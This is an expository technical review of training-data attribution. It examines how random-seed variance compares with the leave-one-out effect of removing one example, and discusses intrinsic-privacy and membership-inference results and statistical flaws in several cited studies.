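# Seed-induced variance versus the effect of removing one training example

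## What it means to remove one example when training is random

Training-data attribution estimates how a trained model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists its uses as valuing data, interpreting model behaviour, and tracing outputs to their sources in copyright questions. Most of the field is based on the counterfactual question of what the model would have done if a given example had not been in the data.

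Training a deep neural network twice on the same data produces two different models, because the starting weights, the order of the data and several other things are random. In many measurements, this randomness changes the model more than removing one example would. People sometimes conclude that the effect of one example is undefined, and sometimes only that it is small compared with the random variation. These are different claims, and distinguishing them requires a few definitions.

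### The leave-one-out effect

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many steps. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

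Now take a training set D, an example z in it, and a query q, which is the test input on which someone wants to measure the effect of z. The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of z on q is

L(q; model trained without z) − L(q; model trained with z)

where L is the loss. A positive value means that the loss on q rose when z went away, so z had been helping. Some authors subtract the other way round, and some put another measurement in place of the loss, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, call LOO retraining an "idealized" method, partly because scoring every example in a dataset of N examples takes N retrainings. The other difficulty is in the wording of the formula, which speaks of "the model trained with z" as though there were only one.

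### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of "random" numbers. The word is also shorthand for all the random choices in a training run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list these choices. The initial weights are random, and the data is shuffled, often again in each epoch. Data augmentation alters each example at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Fine-tuning an existing model involves slightly less randomness, because most of the weights start from known values. In the fine-tuning runs of *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a new seed changed the starting values of a small set of added weights, the data order and the dropout, but not the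 set of training items.

Summers and Dinneen include another source of variation that no seed controls. Computers round every sum, so the order of addition can change the result: in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the partial sums may arrive in a different order each time. Software also contributes, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) gives the example of frameworks that choose between algorithms automatically while running. The discrepancy is tiny at first (Summers and Dinneen measured 0.003% in the output of one operation), but it can grow during training. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), runs with every random choice fixed matched exactly on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU the weights diverged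 within 100 steps.

The hardware effect can be avoided on a single machine, although that paper calls it unavoidable. Summers and Dinneen could switch it off in the GPU library they tested, which reduced speed by about 15%. The paper's claim is better supported across different types of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that the settings that force deterministic operations on one type do not make two types produce the same results. The same seed therefore reproduces a run only on the same kind of hardware with the deterministic settings on.

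### One output, three differences

Write f(D, s) for the output on the query, say its loss, when the training set is D and the seed is s. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, split it into two parts:

f(D, s) = F(D) + ε(D, s)

F(D) is the average output over all seeds. The second part, ε, is the training noise, which is the difference between this seed's output and that average. It averages to zero by definition, so the split assumes only that the average exists. *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Hyland and Tople, 2019) splits the weights in the same way but also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. The noise depends on the data as well as the seed, so a seed that gives a low loss with z in the data may give a high one without it.

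Let D∖z be the dataset without z. Three different quantities now go by the name of "the effect of removing z".

The expected LOO effect compares the averages:

F(D∖z) − F(D)

A comparison of two runs with independent seeds s and s′ gives

f(D∖z, s′) − f(D, s) = [F(D∖z) − F(D)] + ε(D∖z, s′) − ε(D, s)

and a comparison with paired seeds, where both runs use the same s, gives

f(D∖z, s) − f(D, s) = [F(D∖z) − F(D)] + ε(D∖z, s) − ε(D, s)

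Over many seeds, the difference between a run with the example and a run without it averages out to the expected LOO effect, whether the seeds are independent or paired. A single difference also includes seed noise. With independent seeds, the variances of the two noise terms add, so the difference can be far from zero even for an example that has no effect. With paired seeds, the noise cancels to the extent that the seed affects both runs in the same way.

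Suppose the loss on q averages 0.500 with z and 0.502 without it, and a change of seed typically moves it by 0.05. One pair of independent runs might give 0.47 with z and 0.55 without. The difference, 0.08, is forty times the expected effect, and the next pair could easily have the opposite sign. The expected effect is still well defined at 0.002, but it is hard to measure. Adding queries helps less than it might seem to because, as Vary and colleagues point out, one training run serves all the queries, so their noise is correlated.

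A paired difference is worth studying in its own right. It resembles the effect of a drug on one patient, while the expected LOO effect resembles the average effect in a trial. Doctors can never see the same patient both with and without the drug, but we can repeat the same training run without the example. *MAGIC* (2025), which presents a method for this single-run case, distinguishes the usual task of predicting how a *new* model would behave after training on changed data from the single-run task of predicting how a *specific* model would have behaved if its data had been changed. Averaging perfect single-run predictions over seeds gives the answer to the usual task, but that average does not determine the effect in each run.

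For a deep network, the phrase "the effect of removing z" is incomplete unless it specifies a seed or an average over seeds. Bae and colleagues describe the expected effect as the more standardized extension of LOO to neural networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of models that the dataset shapes, so removing an example can change more than the mean. In a small regression task from the paper, removing one point moved the average prediction modestly but made the predictions of retrained models scatter much more widely, which an expected LOO effect would largely miss.

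### Three ways to take an example out

The notation D∖z also hides a practical choice, and for paired seeds the choice matters a great deal.

One way to remove an example z is to keep it in its place and set its weight in the loss to zero. Bae and colleagues write the training step with an adjustable factor on the gradient of z (the direction in which z alone would push the model's parameters). The factor is 1 in ordinary training and 0 for removal, and the rest of the training procedure stays the same. The factor can also take values between 0 and 1, so one can differentiate the result with respect to it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) likewise treats the output as a function of a list of weights, one for each training example. The removal is incomplete if the network uses batch normalization, which rescales internal values using the average over the batch, because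 z still passes through the network and affects the other examples in its batch.

Another way is to delete z from its batch without replacing it. *LoRIF* (2026) does this in its single-removal experiment with the language model GPT-2. The batch that contained the example shrinks from 8 examples to 7, and no example moves up from a later batch to fill the gap. If the loss is averaged over the batch, each remaining example counts for 1/7 of that step instead of 1/8.

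The third way is to delete z from the dataset and let the program shuffle what remains. This happens when someone deletes a line from the data file and reruns the script with the same seed.

A dataset of six examples, A to F, with batches of two, is enough to see the trouble. Say the shuffling routine takes a random number between 0 and 1, goes that fraction of the way along the list of remaining examples, picks the one it lands on, and repeats. Say the seed produces 0.62, 0.22, 0.30, 0.80, 0.10. With six examples, 0.62 of the way along the list lands on D. Now remove C. The list is A, B, D, E, F, and 0.62 of the way along it lands on E. The remaining draws go astray in the same manner:

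| Training run | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six examples | D, B | C, F | A, E |
| C has weight zero | D, B | C (× 0), F | A, E |
| C deleted from its batch | D, B | F | A, E |
| C deleted, data reshuffled with the same seed | E, A | B, F | D |

In the last row every batch has changed, including the one before C would have appeared. Real libraries use other shuffling algorithms, but their results also depend on the length of the list. Shuffling the shorter list also uses fewer random numbers, so if dropout and augmentation draw on the same generator, they change from then on too. The two runs have the same seed and starting weights, but their data orders differ as much as if the seeds were independent. The difference between the runs therefore mostly reflects the new shuffle rather than the effect of C.

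A halfway version keeps the old order but removes C and closes the gap. The batches become (D, B), (F, A) and (E), so every batch from the gap onward changes. *LoRIF* uses this version in a second experiment, which removes groups of 128 or more examples, and warns that the model also takes fewer training steps because each epoch has less data. Hyland and Tople avoid the gap by putting a copy of another example in the empty place, so that batches differ only where the missing example would have appeared. They therefore measure a replacement instead of a removal, and they concede that their choice of substitute may make the data look less influential than it is.

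The reshuffle spoils the paired comparison, and this is easy to miss because the program raises no error and the log shows the same seed for both runs. It does not undermine the expected LOO effect, because over enough seeds it averages out as one more random order.

### Where the difficulty does not arise

The LOO effect is older than deep learning. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace it to work on regression in the 1970s and 1980s, with datasets as small as 24 observations. The training loss for such models is often strictly convex, with a single lowest point. If training reaches that point, the starting weights and the order of the data don't affect the result, so ε is zero and all three differences above are equal.

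The convex case also has a shortcut that avoids retraining, the influence function. At the bottom of the bowl the gradients of all n examples cancel. Take z away and a remainder is left over, of size 1/n times the gradient of z, and the lowest point moves until the gradients cancel again. How far it moves depends on how steeply the bowl curves, which the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the Hessian H, describes. To turn that movement into a change in the loss on q, multiply by the gradient of q:

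LOO effect ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Both gradients and H come from the model trained on all the data.

Suppose the six examples are the numbers A = 1, B = 2, C = 9, D = 3, E = 4 and F = 5, and the "model" is a single number θ that minimizes the average of half the squared distance to them. The best θ is the mean, which is 4 with C and 3 without it. For a query q with the value 2, removing C lowers the loss from 2 to 0.5, so the LOO effect of C is −1.5, and including this outlier made the loss worse. In the formula, the gradient of q is 4 − 2 = 2, the gradient of C is 4 − 9 = −5, and H is 1, which gives (2 × −5)/6, or about −1.67. Neither calculation involves a seed. The two results are close enough for six data points, and the gap closes as n grows.

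Real convex models behave much like this. In a control experiment across 2,047 datasets, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found no variation between seeds for logistic regression, a standard convex classifier, but did find variation for random forests, which build their decision trees partly at random. A convex loss alone is not quite enough, because training also has to converge. Hyland and Tople trained logistic regressions with a fixed step size, which keeps the weights moving around the minimum, and different seeds produced different weights.

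Koh and Liang applied the LOO target and the influence function to deep networks. Their derivation assumes strict convexity, and the formula closely matched real retraining for logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network, where the assumption fails, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still high (0.86). But they measured the actual changes by removing the example and continuing training from the finished weights, rather than retraining from scratch, which could have led to a very different solution.

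A deep network's loss has many low points, and the seed helps determine which one a run reaches. The influence-function formula can still be computed at a run's final weights, but the result also depends on the seed. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence scores vary considerably when only the data order changes. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) takes from the recent literature the rule that one should separate the target from the approximation used to estimate it. This rule is useful whenever an influence function disagrees with a retrained network. The formula may approximate the expected leave-one-out (LOO) effect badly, or the retrained value may be mostly noise, and a low correlation alone does not show which.

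## A new seed and a changed example compared by their effect on the weights

One direct way to compare training noise with the effect of an example is to measure how far each moves the trained model's weights. Hyland and Tople, at Microsoft Research, did this in 2019 with models small enough to train thousands of times.

The experiments used four tasks, each with two possible answers. CIFAR2 consists of photographs of planes and birds, and MNIST-binary of handwritten 3s and 5s. In Adult, the model uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and in Forest it uses map data to distinguish two types of forest. The training sets range from 9,000 examples for CIFAR2 to 378,783 for Forest. Two models were trained on each task, a logistic regression with 50 to 101 weights and a neural network with one hidden layer and 511 to 817 weights. Each combination of task and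 model took between 9,800 and 25,700 training runs.

Each comparison measures the straight-line distance between the final weights of two runs. For the data effect, the runs share a seed, but one dataset lacks example i and the other lacks example j. A copy of a third example fills each gap, so the runs differ in at most two batches per epoch. For the seed effect, the runs use the same dataset and different seeds. In one version, only the data order changes, while in the other the starting weights change too.

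### How far the weights moved

In almost all cases, a new seed moved the weights further than a changed example did. Changing both at once moved them about as far as changing the seed alone.

Hyland and Tople plot the individual distances and tabulate the largest data effect and the standard deviation σ of a weight across seeds. The difference in each weight between two independent runs has variance 2σ², so with d weights the typical (root-mean-square) distance between runs with different seeds is σ√(2d). The last column below applies this formula to their σ, which they measured with varied starting weights.

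| Model and task | Largest data effect | Theoretical bound | σ per weight | Typical seed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, CIFAR2 | 0.057 | 0.314 | 0.083 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST-binary | 0.059 | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.036 | 0.164 | 0.108 | 1.5 |
| Logistic regression, Forest | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 1.1 |
| Network, CIFAR2 | 4.8 | none | 0.44 | 14 |
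| Network, MNIST-binary | 7.7 | none | 0.71 | 23 |
| Network, Adult | 3.9 | none | 0.29 | 12 |
| Network, Forest | 3.3 | none | 0.55 | 18 |

The typical seed effect is about 15 to 57 times the largest data effect for logistic regression, but only three to five times for the networks. In a few pairs of network runs, the changed example moved the weights about as far as a new seed would. Hyland and Tople suspect that the example came up near the start of training in those runs.

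The theoretical bound in the table is 2kLη/B, where k is the number of passes through the data, η the step size, B the batch size and L the steepest slope one example's loss can have. It comes from comparing two runs with the same seed whose training data differ in one example. One step on one example moves the weights by at most ηL, so each time the runs reach the example that differs, they can move up to 2ηL further apart. All other steps use the same examples in both runs, and these steps cannot increase the distance if the loss is smooth and convex and the step size is not too large. After k passes the distance is therefore at most 2kLη, and averaging over a batch divides this by B. For CIFAR2, k is about 7.1, L is √2, η is 0.5 and B is 32, which gives 0.314. The largest observed distance was 0.057, so the bound is loose.

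For a network, the second half of the argument fails because the same training step can move two runs further apart. No such bound was available for the networks, and their data effects were 80 to 170 times larger than those of the logistic regressions.

*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a similar derivation for training with deliberately added random noise. If both runs share a seed, they draw the same noise and it cancels from the difference between their weights at every step, whereas independent noise adds a random walk that grows with the square root of the number of steps. The derivation also treats the gradients of the shared examples as cancelling, which requires something like convexity because runs that have drifted apart compute those gradients at different weights.

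### Why seed noise might protect privacy

Hyland and Tople asked whether training noise could hide a person's record. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' data and publishes the weights. Someone may then try to work out from the weights whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

Differential privacy is the standard way to limit this risk. A randomized training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set E of possible results,

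P(result from D lies in E) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ lies in E) + δ

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record does not change the probability of any result. Apart from the small allowance δ, the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as probable with ε = 1, and at most about 55 times as probable with ε = 4.

The usual way to get such a guarantee is to add normally distributed noise to the result. If one record can move the result by at most a distance Δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, then

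ε = (Δ/σ) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Hyland and Tople asked whether a secret seed already supplies some of this noise. They put the seed's σ into the formula and called the result the intrinsic ε of stochastic gradient descent. A low intrinsic ε would let the hospital add less noise of its own, so the model would lose less accuracy.

For logistic regression with the theoretical bound as Δ, the intrinsic ε was 23.10 on CIFAR2, 18.17 on MNIST-binary, 9.77 on Adult and 3.95 on Forest. With the largest observed data effect as Δ, it fell to between 1.25 and 4.22. For the networks, ε was between 43 and 87 even with the observed effect. Since e^43 is more than a billion billion, values this large give effectively no protection. Longer training did not help the networks, because the data effect grew faster than the seed noise.

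These numbers are not guarantees, because the theorem behind the formula holds only for ε below 1. Hyland and Tople read larger values only as a comparison of Δ with σ. The practical gain was modest. At a target of ε = 1, counting the seed noise towards the required total recovered between 0.03% and 6.46% of the accuracy that logistic regression had lost to added noise, or up to 36% when Δ was set to the observed data effect.

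### Smaller than the noise, and still detectable

The networks have very poor privacy, even though a new seed moves their weights several times further than a changed example does. These results seem contradictory because one would expect the noise from the seed to hide the example's effect.

The two comparisons measure the noise differently. The distance between the weights from two seeds includes the noise in all d weights, which gives σ√(2d). The formula for ε compares the data effect with σ alone, the noise along a single direction.

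Take a network with 10,000 weights. The weight vectors trained from two seeds are typically 141σ apart. If removing an example moves the weights by 10σ, its effect is 14 times smaller than the seed's. But someone who knows the direction of that movement can reduce each trained model to one number, its position along that direction. This number has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, and the removal shifts it by 10σ. A cut-off halfway between the averages with and without the example would misclassify about one model in 3.5 million.

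The CIFAR2 networks were close to this example, with a largest data effect of 10.9σ and a typical distance between seeds of 32σ. But for logistic regression, the largest data effect was at most 0.7σ. A halfway cut-off would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the seed hides much of the effect in that case.

The calculation assumes that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction, with no correlations between weights. Hyland and Tople found that most individual weights were consistent with a normal distribution, but this is little evidence of how the weights vary together. If changing the seed scatters the models ten times more than average along the direction in which the removal shifts them, a 10σ shift is only one standard deviation in that direction and hard to detect. The shift is easier to detect than the calculation implies if the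 scatter in that direction is smaller than average.

It also assumes that the direction is known. Differential privacy allows for an attacker who knows it, because the definition covers every set of results. An experimenter would have to estimate the direction by averaging many runs with the example and many without it. With 10,000 weights and 200 runs of each kind, the error in the estimate would be about as long as the 10σ shift itself, but new models would still show a shift of about 7σ along the estimated direction.

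A more doubtful assumption for networks is that removing an example moves the weights the same way under every seed. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so the weights that respond to the example under one seed may be in a different position under another. The largest data effect in the table comes from one pair of runs that share a seed, and the shift in the average weights may be much smaller. An intrinsic ε above 40 therefore means that this method cannot certify any privacy, but it does not show that an attacker would succeed.

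### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

Attribution is usually about the output on a query, and distance in weights is a poor guide to how much that output changes. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections changes the weights, perhaps by a lot, but the network still computes exactly the same function. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3.6 million ways without changing the function. In networks like these, with ReLU units (which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero), multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten has no effect on any output either.

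The reverse can also happen. When the weights change slightly, only movement along the gradient of the query's loss affects that loss, as in the influence function. A short move along the gradient can therefore change the loss more than a long move perpendicular to it.

Hyland and Tople also trained a small convolutional network with 1,448 weights on all ten handwritten digits. Networks trained from different seeds had weights almost exactly as far apart as random vectors of the same size, yet their accuracy was 93%, give or take 2 points. The seed clearly affects the weights more than changing one example does, but the noise-to-signal ratio for a query has to be calculated by comparing outputs.

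### Later work on randomness as privacy noise

Research in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the hope that training randomness alone protects privacy. *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan, 2025) studies a method that uses randomness at every step, estimating slopes by evaluating the loss at randomly chosen nearby points. In the paper's counterexample, every record is zero, so the loss is flat and the weights never leave their starting point. If one record is changed, the weights move. Anyone who knows the starting point can tell the two cases apart with certainty, however random the steps are, because the noise vanishes when every record is zero. The proof is harder when the starting weights are random, but Gupta and colleagues still construct cases in which the privacy loss grows faster than the number of steps.

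Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, reached a similar result for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, where A starts out random. In the variant that never trains A, one step's update is the gradient matrix G multiplied by AᵀA, apart from the step size. An attacker can guess G, with or without the record in question, and multiply the update by the transpose of the guess. The result is symmetric if the guess is right and almost never symmetric otherwise.

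In 2,000 trials on small images, an attack on LoRA without added noise had an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker knows every other record and can choose the one that differs between the two datasets. The symmetry test is uninformative when the gradient is a single row of numbers. For that case, Hu and colleagues prove that the randomness can be enough, provided the two datasets give nearly parallel gradients.

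*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (Malekmohammadi and Farnadi, 2024) claims the opposite for the same variant, under a condition on the accumulated gradients. Its proof starts from G multiplied by the random matrix once, but the released update contains that matrix twice and the symmetry test exploits the second copy, so the negative result looks more convincing. The paper's experiments are compatible with the negative result because the attacker in them has less knowledge and targets ordinary records. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron emails, the attack's AUC fell from 0.876 with full fine-tuning to 0.614 with a fixed A. On Penn Treebank, it fell only from 0.963 to 0.952.

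Built-in randomness can strengthen the privacy protection from deliberately added noise, which is the part of the original idea that remains true. Hu and colleagues prove this for LoRA's random projection, and *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) calculates the gain from dropout and from training random parts of a model.

Seed noise makes it harder for weaker attackers to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 language models on random halves of a text collection to test whether a model's loss on a record reveals that the model was trained on it. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC was well above chance but stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 records that the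 attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But for many records, the attack was right only about half the time, and a new seed could change the result.

Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found the same instability in smaller classifiers. When the attack was set to raise very few false alarms, the records it flagged as exposed changed a great deal from run to run. Rankings by the attack's underlying score were more stable, so part of the disagreement comes from applying a yes-or-no cutoff to a noisy score.

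## Leave-one-out scores recomputed under new seeds

A direct way to compare how the seed and the removal of one training example affect a model's outputs is to measure the leave-one-out (LOO) effect by retraining, repeat this with a new seed, and check whether the results agree. K and Søgaard (2021) did this in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, when researchers commonly used LOO retraining as the gold standard for evaluating faster attribution methods.

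### Two rankings of the same images

One task was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, with 1,000 training images and 200 test images. The other was to tell the letters A and B apart in CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Cyrillic and Latin letters, with about 800 training images and 200 test images. A small convolutional network was 95% to 100% accurate.

For each test image, K and Søgaard computed the leave-one-out effect of every training image by retraining without it from the same starting weights. They then repeated this with new starting weights and the same data order, and correlated the two lists of scores. Other versions changed only the data order or only the batch size. Each version had four variants, giving six pairs of lists per test image. The last comparison changed both the starting weights and the data order, and averaged over 50 pairs of models.

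| What changed between the two lists | Correlation, MNIST | Shared top tenth, MNIST | Correlation, CoMNIST | Shared top tenth, CoMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.043 | 18.8% | 0.008 | 11.6% |
| Data order | 0.112 | 16.6% | 0.004 | 10.3% |
| Batch size | 0.147 | 27.4% | 0.014 | 13.2% |
| Starting weights and data order | 0.238 | 17.5% | 0.004 | 10.3% |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and unrelated lists would share 10% of their top tenths by chance. Of the 100 digits with the highest scores for a test image, about 19 were still in the top 100 after the starting weights were changed. For the letters, the second list was almost useless for predicting the first.

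The correlations in the table are less precise than they look. Changing the starting weights and the data order together should not produce more agreement than changing either alone, yet the Pearson correlation on MNIST was 0.238 when both changed and at most 0.112 when only one did. A few extreme scores may be the reason, since Pearson correlation is sensitive to them. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, was between 0.037 and 0.050 in all three cases.

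Two features of the experiment also made agreement harder to find. The tasks were so easy that most test losses were probably close to zero whichever image was removed. The paper's definition of LOO fixes the starting weights and hyperparameters but not the batches, so reshuffling may have added noise to every score.

Wang and Jia (2022, *Data Banzhaf*) found much the same on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. They scored each training image by how much removing it changed accuracy on a held-out set, rather than the loss on one query, and repeated the calculation with five seeds. The average rank correlation between seeds was about 0.001. Fewer than 10% of the images in the top half of the ranking stayed there in all five runs, compared with about 6% for five random rankings.

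### The case against LOO as a gold standard

K and Søgaard concluded that LOO should not be the gold standard for deep networks, mainly because it is unstable. If the reference LOO scores change with the seed, an attribution method can score well against one run and badly against the next, and we learn little about the method from either result. They think the LOO definition makes sense only for convex problems.

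K and Søgaard argue that the change in loss after removing an example z is not the influence of z alone. If z first appears at step k, removing it changes the weights at every later step, so all the other examples update the model from different weights. This is a fair objection if the aim is to divide credit for the final loss among the training examples. But the counterfactual effect of removing z includes everything that follows from the removal, including the altered effect of the other examples. K and Søgaard also say LOO assumes that the scores of all examples add up to the total reduction in loss. The definition doesn't require this, and Wang and Jia place LOO in a family of data values that can add up to any total.

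Leave-one-out (LOO) scores can also miss a training point's importance for reasons unrelated to seeds. Suppose two training points of the same class sit close together near the boundary between the classes. Removing either one leaves the boundary where it was, because the other holds it in place, but removing both shifts it a long way. Each point's LOO effect is near zero even though the pair matters a lot. The same thing happens in convex models, so it limits what we can learn from any LOO score, however precisely we measure it.

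As a replacement, K and Søgaard proposed averaging influence scores over many models trained with different starting weights and data orders. For LOO, this average is the expected LOO effect, and Bae and colleagues credit the idea to them. The proposal seems to conflict with the claim that LOO makes no sense outside convex problems, because the expected LOO effect is meaningful for a non-convex network. The remaining question is whether it can be measured with a practical amount of computation.

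### How many seeds the average needs

K and Søgaard tested whether averaging makes leave-one-out scores more reproducible by averaging the scores over two separate sets of 20 models and correlating the two averages. Averaging raised the correlation from 0.238 to 0.595 for MNIST but barely changed it for CoMNIST, where it went from 0.004 to 0.007.

A standard formula from the theory of measurement helps to interpret this. Treat each score as the expected LOO effect of a training image plus noise from the seed. Let S be the variance of the expected effects across training images, and N the variance of the noise. If the noise in two lists is independent, the correlation between them is

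r = S / (S + N)

so the noise-to-signal ratio N/S is (1 − r)/r. A correlation of 0.238 gives a ratio of about 3, and 0.004 gives about 250. Averaging over k seeds divides N by k, and the correlation between two such averages becomes

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With k = 20, the formula predicts 0.86 for MNIST and 0.07 for CoMNIST, both higher than K and Søgaard measured. But the single-run correlations are too uncertain to expect a close match. The other MNIST values, 0.043 and 0.112, would give predictions of 0.47 and 0.72, on either side of the observed 0.595.

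If the single-run correlation for CoMNIST is really 0.004, the formula implies that two averages need about 250 models each to correlate at 0.5 and about 2,200 each to reach 0.9. If it is really zero, all the training images have the same expected effect on the query, and averaging more models will not raise the correlation. An experiment with 20 models cannot distinguish these cases, so it does not support the stronger claim that the effect is undefined, and it does not show that the effect is measurable.

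The MNIST result contains some real signal, but probably from a minority of images. The ordinary correlation between the 20-model averages was 0.595, but the rank correlation was only 0.130. This would happen if a few training images had large, repeatable effects, as strongly memorised examples can, and the order of the rest was mostly noise.

### A significance test for every pair of images

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, argued that users need to know both the average leave-one-out effect and how large it is relative to the noise. They treated the effect as a random quantity that depends on the seed, and tested whether its mean differs from zero for each pair of training and test images.

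They used two small datasets so they could cover every pair of a training image and a test image. One has 150 training and 900 test images of three MNIST digits, or 135,000 pairs. The other has 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, or 250,000 pairs. To remove a training image, they set its weight in the loss to zero. They trained ten models on the full data and ten without each training image, and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each of the last five epochs. Every pair therefore has 50 losses with the training image and 50 without it.

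In one version, the ten runs had different starting weights, and each set was used to train on both the full and the reduced data. In the other version, all runs had the same starting weights and the data order varied. For the three digits, each version takes 1,510 training runs.

The result for each pair is a p-value. This is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if removing the image had no effect on average. Researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the p-values over all pairs:

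| Network | What varied | Mean p-value, three digits | Mean p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Three-layer convolutional | Starting weights | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Two-layer convolutional | Data order | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |
| Vision transformer | Data order | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The paper gives two values for what seems to be the same CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.487 in its main results and 0.623 elsewhere.

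Nguyen and colleagues concluded from these numbers that noise is often larger than the LOO effect, and that the starting weights contribute more of the noise than the data order does. They took the low value of 0.025 to mean that almost every training digit affects every test digit consistently, provided the starting weights stay the same.

Nguyen and colleagues also concluded that larger models are noisier, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Their main comparison is between p-values of 0.370 for the three-layer network and 0.025 for the two-layer network. According to two tables in the appendix, however, the three-layer experiments varied the starting weights, as the table above assumes. The fair comparison is then with the two-layer network's p-values under varied starting weights, 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, and the extra layer makes almost no difference. The vision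 transformer does have much higher p-values, but it was pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned with LoRA, which trained slightly fewer weights than the three-layer network has. A pretrained model may depend less on any one of 150 digits, which would raise the p-value without any extra noise.

The mean p-value did not change consistently with the amount of training data. With varied starting weights, it was 0.058 for the digits with 30 training images, 0.714 with 90 and 0.374 with 180. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.54 and 0.70 for every size from 100 to 600. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that more data first adds noise, because there are more ways to fill the batches, and later reduces it, because each image has less effect on the model. But a smaller effect per image would raise the p-value unless the noise fell faster than the effect. When they trained on all 60,000 MNIST images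 and tested 1,000 pairs, the mean p-value was 0.761.

### Counting 2,500 differences between 100 models

The test itself has a flaw. With T models on each side, Nguyen and colleagues subtract every loss with the image from every loss without it. This makes T² differences, or 2,500 when T is 50. They compute the mean and the variance V of these differences, and then

t = mean difference / √(V/T²)

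A large t, positive or negative, gives a small p-value. Dividing V by T² would be right if the 2,500 differences were independent, but they come from only 100 losses, each used in 50 differences. If all the models were independent, the variance of the mean difference would be V/T, so the formula makes t about seven times too large (√50).

Checkpoints from the same run are not independent either, because they share the same starting weights and almost all of their training history. In the extreme case where the five checkpoints are identical, each side has only ten independent models, and t is about 16 times too large (√250).

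Copying each of ten models per side five times adds no new information, but it raises T from 10 to 50 and increases t fivefold. Nguyen and colleagues report that their results became more stable as they counted more checkpoints, so they used all five. The formula would produce at least some of this improvement even if the extra checkpoints were copies.

A similar problem arises in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Researchers often run a randomised unlearning method many times on one trained model. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains why these repetitions usually cannot make up for training only one model, and uses 75 training seeds instead. Similarly, extra checkpoints average out the fluctuations late in a run but not the differences between runs.

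Both mistakes make the p-values too small, so noise looks like a real effect. If the difference for a pair is half of its true standard error, the p-value is about 0.6, but multiplying t by seven lowers it below 0.001. This bias is harmless for the main conclusion, since most pairs failed a test that was too easy to pass, but it undermines the claim that almost every training digit affects every test digit.

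That claim is also weak because all 150 comparisons for a test digit use the same full-data models. If those models happen to have a high loss on the digit, every removal seems to help, and the test can produce 150 significant results where there are no effects. Using more test digits gives limited protection, because Vary and colleagues' point about shared training runs applies here too. The 135,000 p-values come from 1,510 runs, so they are correlated.

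Yet the published p-values are too high to be explained by these faults alone. If no training image had any effect, a correct test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Real effects and an inflated t-statistic both lower that mean. But the mean was above 0.5 in 12 of the 18 experiments in the paper's full list, and in the experiment on all of MNIST.

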